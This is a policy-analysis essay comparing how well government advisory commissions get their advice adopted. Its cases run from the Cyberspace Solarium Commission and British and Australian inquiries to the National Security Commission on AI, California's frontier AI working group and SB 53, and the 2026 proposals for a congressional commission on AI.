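The Congressional Research Service describes default adoption as a way for legislators to "tie their hands" and escape the charge that they failed to save a local base. A member can vote against the closure list, tell voters so, and know that the base will close anyway. This weaker accountability may be acceptable if it leads to a better set of bases. It would be much harder to accept on a question such as who should pay more tax, where voters disagree about the goal.

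### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission: bills instead of a default

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had no default to rely on, so it depended on its draft bills and on the four serving legislators among its members. Its co-chairs were Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican. Another member, Representative Jim Langevin, chaired the Armed Services subcommittee that dealt with cyber policy. The legislators could argue for a provision in private meetings that a retired commissioner can't attend.

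They used the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s. A small provision that would never get its own vote can become law as part of it. The bill for fiscal year 2021 created a national cyber director in the White House, the commission's best-known proposal, and required a national cyber exercise every two years. The bill for 2023 gave a legal basis to a new cyber bureau at the State Department. The National Security Commission on AI also used the defence bill.

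Some of the commission's recommendations can't be passed through the defence bill. The commission wanted each chamber to create a single committee on cybersecurity, but Congress has shown "no appetite" for it, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025). The 9/11 Commission had met the same resistance from committee chairs. By October 2025 Congress also hadn't created the bureau of cyber statistics that the cybersecurity commission wanted, or protected companies from liability when they follow federal orders during an attack.

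### Counting what happened

The same 2021 defence law required the commission to review its recommendations every year. The commission closed as a government body in late 2021, according to CPO Magazine, and FDD's successor project took over tracking the recommendations. The government has no duty to respond to the project's findings.

The reviewers put each recommendation into one of five categories. "Implemented" means that Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order, or someone has taken other definitive action. "Nearing implementation" covers partial measures and proposals with a clear path to approval. "On track" can apply even when officials are only considering the idea. The last two categories cover stalled proposals and proposals that face serious barriers. The table converts the published percentages for the original 82 recommendations into counts.

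| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track | Stalled or facing serious barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 36 | 17 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 8 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 14 | 11 |

The first two columns of the 2022 row add up to FDD's figure of 58 percent, but 23 of those 48 recommendations weren't finished. The fully implemented share was 30.5 percent, almost the same as the 31 percent full-adoption rate that FDD reports for Tama's commissions without a crisis. The comparison is rough because Tama counted main proposals, while the Solarium reviewers counted all recommendations. But it suggests that the commission's record was more ordinary than the 58 percent figure implies. More notably, the number kept rising for two more years.

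Summaries based on these categories can also be generous. Ma and Montgomery write that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those in later papers, are implemented or nearly so. Their chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, which is 68 percent.

### Why the count went backwards

In 2025 the number of implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29. CyberScoop noted that none of the four earlier assessments had found a decline.

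Most of the setbacks that Ma and Montgomery describe came from the executive branch. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber defence agency, by nearly 17 percent and its staff by about a third. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced that she was closing a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats. The administration also abolished the council that had given companies legal protection when they shared information with the government. Congress resisted some of the cuts. A House committee proposed cutting the cybersecurity agency by only 5 percent.

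A reform can weaken even while the law that established it remains in force, as the State Department's cyber bureau shows. The bureau's top post had been vacant since January 2025, and the department was cutting the bureau's staff and funding and splitting up its experts. Ma and Montgomery therefore downgraded the reform from fully to partly implemented.

Their decision was reasonable, but it means that the count mixes adoption with implementation. A recommendation can enter the top category because Congress has passed a law, then drop out because nobody is carrying out the law properly. The fall would have been smaller if the reviewers had counted only laws and orders still in force, and the rise might have been smaller if they had judged staffing and money as strictly in earlier years. The reviewers also have an interest in the result, since they use the reversal to argue for five new priorities,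 four of them about restoring or strengthening things the commission had backed.

The cyber director's office has lasted, but its position is weak. It can review what agencies plan to spend on cybersecurity but can't make them change those plans. The defence bill secured the office, but it couldn't ensure that the president had confidence in the director. In November 2026 the White House replaced the third director, Sean Cairncross, with an acting one, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). A source told ABC News that Cairncross had been fired.

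By 2025, three of the commission's four legislators, Gallagher, Langevin and Senator Ben Sasse, had also left Congress, and only King remained. More supporters in Congress might have defended some budgets, but they could hardly have stopped a president from reorganising his own agencies.

### Duties to reply in Britain and Australia

The Inquiries Act 2005 lets a British minister set up a public inquiry that can compel witnesses. The minister must publish the report and put it before Parliament. The Act as passed doesn't require the government to respond, although governments normally do.

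Britain has often failed to follow up its inquiries. In 2018 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, examined 26 inquiries that had finished since 2005. They had cost £239 million in total and taken 40 months on average, and nobody in central government was responsible for tracking what became of their recommendations. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990.

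In September 2024, a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent committee of both Houses to monitor what governments did with inquiry recommendations. The same month, the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, asked for a legal duty to keep a public record of recommendations and of the government's response to each. Ministers would have to give reasons for rejecting any recommendation and report to Parliament every year. In February 2025, the government promised to publish such a record.

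The Grenfell inquiry had good reason to doubt that replies are enough. After an earlier fire killed six people in Lakanal House, a London tower block, a coroner wrote to the government in March 2013, advising it to clarify its guidance on fire safety in buildings. The law requires the recipient of such a letter to answer within 56 days, though a coroner isn't a commission. The minister, Eric Pickles, replied in May and promised a review of the guidance. The government still hadn't finished the review when Grenfell Tower burned four years later.

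Something similar happened to the inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, which made 20 final recommendations in October 2022. The government replied the following May that it "accepted the need to act" on 19 of them. That wording let ministers agree with a recommendation without promising to carry it out. Two years after the report, the inquiry's chair, Alexis Jay, complained that none of the 20 had been implemented.

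Australian royal commissions have similar powers, and the federal government has no general legal duty to answer them either. Some commissions have tried to create such a duty by asking for a response. In December 2017 the royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions asked governments to respond within six months and then report on their progress every year for five years. The federal government met the first deadline. It accepted 104 of the 122 recommendations that concerned it, outright or in principle. A national compensation scheme that the commission had proposed in 2015 opened in July 2018. Public anger was intense and the survivors were well organised, so the deadline was probably only part of the reason the government acted.

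An older Australian case shows how little an implementation rate may reveal. In 1991 a royal commission on Aboriginal deaths in custody made 339 recommendations. In 2018 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed them for the federal government and concluded that governments had fully implemented 64 percent, mostly implemented 14 percent, partly implemented 16 percent and done nothing about 6 percent. Those rates are very high by the standards of the American studies, but a group of academics objected that Deloitte had relied heavily on governments' own accounts and had counted policies and programmes without checking whether they worked. One of the commission's main aims had been to put fewer Aboriginal people in prison, but their share of the prison population had doubled, from about 14 percent to 28 percent.

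### Consultation in Sweden and Norway

Swedish governments use temporary committees of inquiry as an ordinary step in making laws, often long before any crisis. The government writes the committee's instructions and appoints its members, who may be legislators, experts or a single investigator. The responsible ministry then sends the committee's report to public agencies, local governments, unions, businesses and other groups for written comment. The constitution requires the government to seek the views of the agencies concerned. State agencies that receive the report have to answer, while private groups can choose whether to. Recipients normally get about three months to reply.

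The ministry then decides whether to write a bill. If it does, it summarises the comments and explains its choices to parliament. Norway's process is similar, usually allowing three months for comments, with a minimum of six weeks.

A government learns from consultation who will oppose a proposal, and why, before it commits itself. Consultation also makes a report awkward to ignore, because dozens of organisations have spent time on it. But the government can still ignore it, and neither country sets a deadline for a bill.

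An implementation rate for these committees would be hard to interpret. A Swedish government often appoints a committee because it already plans to legislate, so the committee may have had little influence on a bill that follows its report. The same problem makes American executive commissions look influential, but it is stronger in Sweden.

### Replies or action?

The devices differ most in what happens if everybody in government does nothing.

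| Device | Who must act | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US base closure list, once the president has sent it to Congress | Opponents in Congress | 45 days | The closures go ahead |
| Solarium draft bills | Legislators and the president | No deadline, but a defence bill comes every year | No change |
| Response under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | The president, for committees that advise him | One year | No change |
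| UK public inquiry | Ministers, by custom | No deadline in the 2005 Act | No change |
| English coroner's letter | Whoever receives it | 56 days | No change |
| Australian royal commission | Governments, by custom | Whatever the commission asks for | No change |
| Swedish consultation | State agencies asked to comment | About three months | The report lapses |

A duty to respond reliably produces a response, but the Lakanal House and child abuse cases suggest that it doesn't reliably produce anything more, since a minister can satisfy the duty with a promise. These cases are well-known failures, so they can't show how often that happens. A fair test would compare similar reports with and without the duty and check what departments did as well as what they wrote.

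A government's reply can still be useful if someone plans to follow it up. Brian Langstaff chaired the British inquiry into infected blood, which reported in May 2024 on how patients had caught HIV and hepatitis from National Health Service treatment. He gave the government a year to accept his recommendations or explain why not, and kept the inquiry open in the meantime. When victims complained about the compensation scheme, he held more hearings and published a further report in July 2025. That month, ministers agreed to several of the changes it recommended.

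Langstaff had no more power to order compensation than any other chair. But he still had an official post, a staff and the right to call ministers as witnesses, which most commissioners lose within weeks of reporting. A legislature that wants a duty to respond to lead to action could copy this by keeping a small part of the commission open for a year or two, or by having a permanent committee question the minister about each promise. This would leave the government much freer than default adoption would, and it wouldn't require the parties to agree on the goal in advance.

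## What have advisory panels on AI achieved?

No AI panel has had a rule like the one for military base closures, which put recommendations into effect by default. AI panels have instead relied on draft bills, friendly legislators and sponsors who already wanted advice. Their record is short, and only one, the National Security Commission on AI, closely resembles the bipartisan commissions described so far.

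As that commission's members were starting work, Tama and Kirchhoff (2019) told them in *What Makes Commissions Successful* how often the government had adopted earlier commissions' main recommendations. They classed the new commission as an agenda commission. The government had fully adopted 31 percent of such commissions' main recommendations and partly adopted another 17 percent, compared with 56 and 15 percent for crisis commissions. They wrote that a "betting political scientist" would guess that about half of the new commission's proposals would lead to some government action.

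### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in August 2018, in the same annual defence law that set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Its job was to review advances in AI and recommend how the United States should use them for national security. Legislators chose 12 of the 15 members, the Pentagon chose two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chairman. The commission had a budget of about $5 million a year and a staff of 26 (Simonite, 2021, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*).

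The law called for a report within six months, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018). The commission lasted until October 2021 but released proposals throughout. It published an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, according to Datanami, with extra memos in between. One memo, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, was released in March 2020, in time for that year's defence bill, and included a funding table and an appendix of bill text.

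The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the bill Congress passed that December. One required the director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to report directly to the deputy secretary of defence. Another used an existing exchange programme to bring in specialists from technology companies. Others covered testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking, training personnel offices to hire AI experts, and funding civilian research, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021).

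The members unanimously approved their 756-page final report in March 2021. They again supplied draft laws, along with draft executive orders for the president. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) summarised the report for two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony*. The members wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. They also wanted a new academy to train digital specialists for the government and a White House council on technology led by the vice president. They asked the government to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

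Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, called the commission's final report "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final* (2021). The AI commission also had supporters in Congress. Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democratic subcommittee chairman who served on the Solarium Commission, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, had led the effort to create it. In 2021 they won a committee's approval, by voice vote, for 11 amendments based on its proposals, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*.

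Several of the commission's ideas survived into the final defence law of December 2021, although Lamberth (2021), an analyst at a Washington think tank, wanted stronger measures on recruitment and research infrastructure. The law also created an unusually specific duty to respond, much stricter than the one in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, the defence secretary had to tell Congress every year for two years whether he would carry out each recommendation that concerned his department. He had to give a timetable and the resources required for each one he accepted, and justify any refusal. He also had to brief the defence committees on progress and spending.

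### How much of its advice did Congress take?

Nobody seems to have published what share of the commission's proposals became law. The 19 provisions aren't enough to calculate it, because the commission kept making recommendations after the law passed. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, said only that Congress had passed "many" of its legislative proposals (Bajraktari, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). So we can't tell whether the commission beat the forecast.

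Congress readily adopted proposals to change reporting lines, hiring and training in the Pentagon, but expensive and wide-ranging proposals did worse. The commission's members had wanted to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $8 billion in 2024. In May 2024 the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was still urging Congress to reach $32 billion "as soon as possible" (*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

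In his statement to the senators, Bajraktari was also still asking for the White House council and a national research resource that would give academics access to computing power and data. The National Science Foundation later started the resource as a pilot. A House bill drafted in June 2026, more than five years after the final report, would give it a permanent legal basis.

The evidence that the commission made a difference is strongest for the small provisions. Its staff had written bill text, the sponsors said they were carrying out its recommendations, and public pressure is unlikely to have led Congress to put the Joint AI Center's reporting line into a defence bill. The evidence is weaker for larger policies. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion to support American chipmaking, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The commission had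 recommended both kinds of measure, but so had many others, and a worldwide chip shortage gave Congress a separate reason to spend the money. The commission's spokesperson also credited it with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department, but the Solarium Commission had wanted one too.

### Did industry members shape the advice?

Besides Schmidt, the members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and became Amazon's chief executive in 2021; Safra Catz, the co-chief executive of Oracle; Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's director of research. These companies competed for Pentagon contracts. The commission recommended that the Pentagon build a platform for AI projects using "a pool of vetted cloud companies" and buy commercial AI to automate paperwork. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the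 industry, told Simonite that the commission was "extraordinarily conflicted". The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told Hendrix in *AI and National Security* that its members were basically current and former executives of big technology companies.

Suchman's description is exaggerated. The five people named above made up a third of the commission, and Bajraktari told Simonite that most members came from outside the industry. A spokesperson for Schmidt said Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics paperwork. But outsiders could check very little of this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, won a lawsuit for the commission's records and received the members' ethics forms with the details blacked out. The records also included Tama and Kirchhoff's memo, without most of its practical advice. According to his biography in the memo, Kirchhoff was then working for Schmidt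 Futures, a philanthropic venture founded by Schmidt and his wife.

Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, thought the commission's recommendations leaned heavily towards using AI rather than constraining it. According to EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), the members did propose compulsory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. In December 2022 Congress told the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices when it wrote rules for federal agencies. But these measures covered the government's own use of AI, and the members didn't ask Congress to limit what companies could build.

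It is hard to know whether their jobs explain this. The law required them to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage", and a commission of retired generals might have given much the same advice. More seriously, the panel would have had little credibility if Congress had asked it about limits on developers, because a third of its members had worked for companies that such limits would affect.

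### California's working group on frontier models

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down completely and an outside auditor. They couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The fine for a first offence could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, which would be at least $10 million for a model of that size.

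Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do.

He then asked three people to lead a working group on how to regulate frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court. A single governor appointed this expert panel and did not balance it by party, so its authority came from its members' knowledge and the universities behind them.

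California's working group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released its final report on June 17 (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offered principles rather than bill text. It drew on the history of other industries, including tobacco, whose companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers likewise know more about their models' risks than anyone else, so the group put most weight on making them disclose what they know. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify".

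Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the report. The table compares the vetoed bill, the group's advice and the new bill. It is based mainly on an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| Issue | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Required, with a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Disclose risks and how developers reduce them | Publish a safety framework and follow it, with no set standard |
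| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Independent evaluation | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Report to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days |
| Changing which models the law covers | A new state board | A way to update both the thresholds and the measures used | Yearly advice from the technology department, for legislators to decide |

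Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto and about three and a half months after the final report. Even the 9/11 Commission waited longer after its report for its main law. The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

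### Was it the report or the weaker bill?

The timing and the text both suggest that the working group influenced the bill. The committee's analysts quoted the report to explain the bill section by section, and described the bill as an attempt to implement the report. By vetoing an earlier bill while promising to act, the governor had also given legislators a strong reason to base the next one on his own experts' advice. In Tama's terms, the group had an executive creator, a narrow subject and a champion in Wiener, who had already gotten one bill through the legislature.

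The other explanation is that Newsom signed SB 53 because it required much less of companies. It had no state board, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Late amendments in response to opponents removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took away the attorney general's power to update the bill's scope. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill, but several industry associations still opposed it or wanted more changes.

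Newsom signed SB 53 even though it did not address his first objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, which favours this second explanation. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for the richest companies. The fall in cost and liability was probably necessary. The report helped by giving legislators a respectable argument for starting with disclosure, and by letting a governor who had vetoed one AI safety bill sign another without seeming to reverse himself.

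The working group therefore got duties imposed on private developers, which the national commission never tried to do. It succeeded most on disclosure. Where its advice pointed towards stronger outside checks, the legislature took the mildest version. It is too early to know whether the published frameworks have made any model safer, and the first yearly summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027.

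### The House task force and the Great American AI Act

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives created a 24-member task force to recommend how Congress should deal with AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led it. It included no private citizens, so it wasn't an advisory commission, but its members came from 20 committees and could introduce their own proposals.

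The House AI task force's 253-page report of December 2024 covered subjects from copyright to hiring AI specialists for the government. According to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, the members thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to settle AI policy in a single year. The report pleased people who wanted different things from Congress, partly because it left the hardest choices open. In Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, one commentator praised its humility and hoped Congress would rein in state AI laws, while a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now welcomed its attention to civil rights.

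In April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu put many of its proposals into one bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, which covered standards, research, education, federal agencies' use of AI, help for workers and penalties for AI-enabled fraud. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) called the bill "something of a placeholder" until a new Congress met in January, because several committees would have to approve it and little time was left.

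Five weeks later Obernolte published a different plan, a draft of the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the draft "differs wildly" from the task force's report but keeps some of its priorities. It omits the use of copyrighted work to train models, a major theme of the report, and discrimination by AI systems, which the report also discussed. It adds twice-yearly audits of large developers by licensed private organisations, and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government. The draft would also give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

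These rules for developers came mostly from outside the task force. Zweifel-Keegan traces the transparency, incident and whistleblower provisions to similar measures in California, New York and Illinois, and the audits to the Illinois bill. President Trump had also moved towards oversight of frontier models in an executive order two days before the draft came out. So the California working group may have influenced the federal draft more than the House's own panel did, though only through a state law that other legislators imitated. The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and California's law would be among the first affected.

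A second House panel, the Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy set up by House Democrats, opposed the draft the day it appeared, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026)). This opposition made a bipartisan draft look less bipartisan. A one-party panel can help its party agree on a position and bargain over a bill, but it can't show legislators that both parties would accept a proposal.

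By mid-2026 neither of Obernolte's packages had become law, and the task force reaches Tama's two-year limit in December 2026. The task force has achieved little for a panel whose members could vote on legislation, though it has produced bills and kept a few legislators of both parties working together, which may matter later.

### Advice on institutions: a federal committee and a UN panel

In the defence law of December 2020, Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee as a standing body to advise the president. The commerce secretary appointed its first 27 members, from companies, universities and campaign groups, in 2022. In their first annual report, in May 2023, the members asked the government to fill vacant AI posts, support the standards agency's work on AI risks, fund the national research resource and create a White House council on emerging technology.

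That October, President Biden ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers and told the National Science Foundation to start the research resource as a pilot. The committee deserves at most some of the credit, since the National Security Commission had already proposed the research resource and a similar council. The release of ChatGPT between the committee's appointment and its report also gave the White House a much stronger reason to act than another set of recommendations did.

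The United Nations had more visible success with a temporary panel. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts from governments, companies and universities to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven proposals in September 2024, including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office at the UN. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the dialogue and a 40-member scientific panel.

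Governments agreed in principle to a scientific panel and a dialogue three days after the final report came out, as part of a broader agreement on digital policy that they had been negotiating for months. The final report can't have persuaded them that quickly. The advisory body's interim report of December 2023 and its consultations may have, though other people had long been suggesting a scientific panel for AI modelled on the one for climate change. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so the General Assembly created a new source of advice without taking on any obligation to restrict AI.

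### How quickly an executive can end its own panels

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees. He said the department was getting rid of misused resources.

One of the panels was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden had ordered the department to set up in 2021. Its officials and private experts investigated major cyberattacks. In 2024 they blamed a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts on a series of avoidable mistakes at Microsoft, and Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for all of them. The members were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American telephone companies, when they lost their posts, and they never published a report on it.

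The order also removed all the members of the AI Safety and Security Board, which the department had created in April 2024 to advise on AI in power grids, transport and other essential services. Its members had included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In November 2024 the board had helped produce a voluntary framework for dividing safety responsibilities among AI developers, cloud companies and the operators of those services, but the administration that requested the framework left office two months later.

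Neither board was protected by its record or its prominent members, because the department had chosen those members and could remove them. Creating the boards by statute might not have protected them either. Congress created the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, in 1950, but presidents appoint its members, and in April 2026 Trump dismissed all of them. Legislators had nominated most members of the National Security Commission on AI, so a president who disliked its work would have found it much harder to remove them. Who appoints a panel's members seems to matter at least as much to its survival as whether a law created it.

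### The private panels of 2026

Private organisations have since started commissions too. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, published the report of its eight-month commission on American leadership in AI. The members made recommendations on innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and alliances. Their main next step is a national scorecard to track how the United States is doing in each. They also wanted clear safeguards, because they saw public trust as a condition of competing successfully. By their count, the leading AI companies released about 18 frontier models while the commission was sitting, roughly one every two weeks.

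The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce is more clearly bipartisan. Its leaders are Gina Raimondo, Biden's former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute host it. According to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, members from business, labour, universities and government have a year to write practical plans for several possible futures, partly in the hope of influencing presidential candidates. The Iraq Study Group's report may have influenced policy that way, through Obama's campaign.

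It is too early to judge either commission by whether governments adopt its advice, because the first reported only in June 2026 and the second has published no findings. Neither has a government sponsor waiting for its advice, so each will need to find someone to champion it. One advantage they have over the homeland security boards is that no president can dismiss their members.

### Do panels do better on spending and organisation than on limits?

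The table groups the main proposals by what they asked of the government or of companies.

| Type of proposal | Adopted | Refused, weakened or still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising government | Changes to Pentagon AI offices and hiring, the UN scientific panel | The White House technology council |
| Spending | New research and training programmes in defence laws | $32 billion a year for civilian AI research |
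| Disclosure by developers | California's safety frameworks and incident reports | Similar federal rules, still a draft in June 2026 |
| Outside checks on developers | A duty in California to disclose how outside evaluators took part | Compulsory audits in California |

Panels have succeeded in changing how government is organised, especially when a change affected a single department. They have been less successful at securing spending than supporters of the National Security Commission sometimes imply. The commission secured many modest programmes, but Congress would have had to cut other spending or borrow to provide the $32 billion a year it sought, and the panel's reputation didn't make that easier. The Kerner Commission's housing plan ran into the same problem.

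Few panels have proposed limits on AI, so there are too few cases to calculate a success rate for such proposals. Most sponsors asked how to use AI or stay ahead in it, and the members answered that question. A table that shows many adopted proposals on organisation and few on limits therefore reflects what governments asked as well as what they were willing to accept.

California is the exception, and it suggests that a panel can win adoption of limits that impose little burden on companies and that several of them already meet voluntarily. For most frontier developers, publishing a safety framework is such a requirement. Opponents concentrated on provisions such as audits, which let an outsider find that a company has broken its own rules, and the working group had no way to defend those provisions after its report was published.

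## Would a bipartisan commission suit frontier AI oversight?

As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety, although dozens of its members had proposals for one. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on January 3, 2027. President Trump opposes new regulation of AI companies. Legislators and think tanks have suggested several kinds of panel to help Congress decide what to do, and Trump has set up a group of his own officials.

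### The proposals of 2026

The proposal closest to a classic congressional commission comes from Zoë Baird, who advised Gina Raimondo at the Commerce Department. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, called in October for a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and people from public interest groups and companies, AI developers among them. She wants it to answer four questions:

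- What is the federal government's role, and which capabilities does it need to build?
- What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies and a government safety review now, without waiting for the answers. Her article leaves open who would appoint the commission's members and whether they could issue subpoenas.

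She cites the 9/11 Commission and the Aspin-Brown Commission as precedents. Aspin-Brown is a less encouraging precedent than she implies, since Tama's interviewees rated its influence slightly below the median. She also cites a task force on information and national security, convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she used to run. By her account, the task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence within six months, and agencies had begun to use the plan before the 9/11 Commission took it up. The example suggests that a privately hosted commission can do useful work while Congress is still arguing about an official one, though she isn't a neutral judge of the task force's work.

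The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill written by Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, would create a commission with ten voting members. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each appoint three, and the two minority leaders would each appoint two. Each leader would have to pick one serving legislator, and the other six members would be outside experts. Four deputy cabinet secretaries would sit on the commission without a vote. The co-chairs, one from each party, would both be members of Congress and could sign subpoenas. The bill provides $5.25 million.

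This appointment formula would give the party that controls Congress six votes out of ten, and a simple majority could approve the report. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had the same 6–4 split, and its members divided along party lines.

The bill also covers a different subject from Baird's. The commission would publish forecasts of jobs and tax revenue seven months after the bill became law, and after 13 months it would recommend laws on education, retraining, unemployment insurance, taxation and competitiveness. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reported in March that the sponsors presented it as a way to help workers adapt. The long list of topics includes robots, electricity for data centres and self-driving vehicles, but not the testing of frontier models. There is no sign that the bill has advanced, and it will lapse when the present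 Congress ends in January.

Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, have proposed a different advisory body, a commission on human dignity focused particularly on bioethics, according to EIN Presswire's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*. So neither of these Senate bills would create a commission on frontier AI oversight.

Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that has also proposed a different approach. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a temporary committee of legislators from both chambers. The think tank is concerned about automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones, and considers the danger urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

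Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI in the House. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. As of December 4, senators hadn't decided whether to create a new committee of their own, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

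Trump announced his "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and its other three members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The group will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, but it isn't an advisory commission, because no private citizen belongs to it. Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have, or whether he would review the most advanced models.

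The group doesn't appear to have published any advice yet. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to work with it. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, one of the task force's jobs is to advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". This suggests that the administration has already decided part of its policy.

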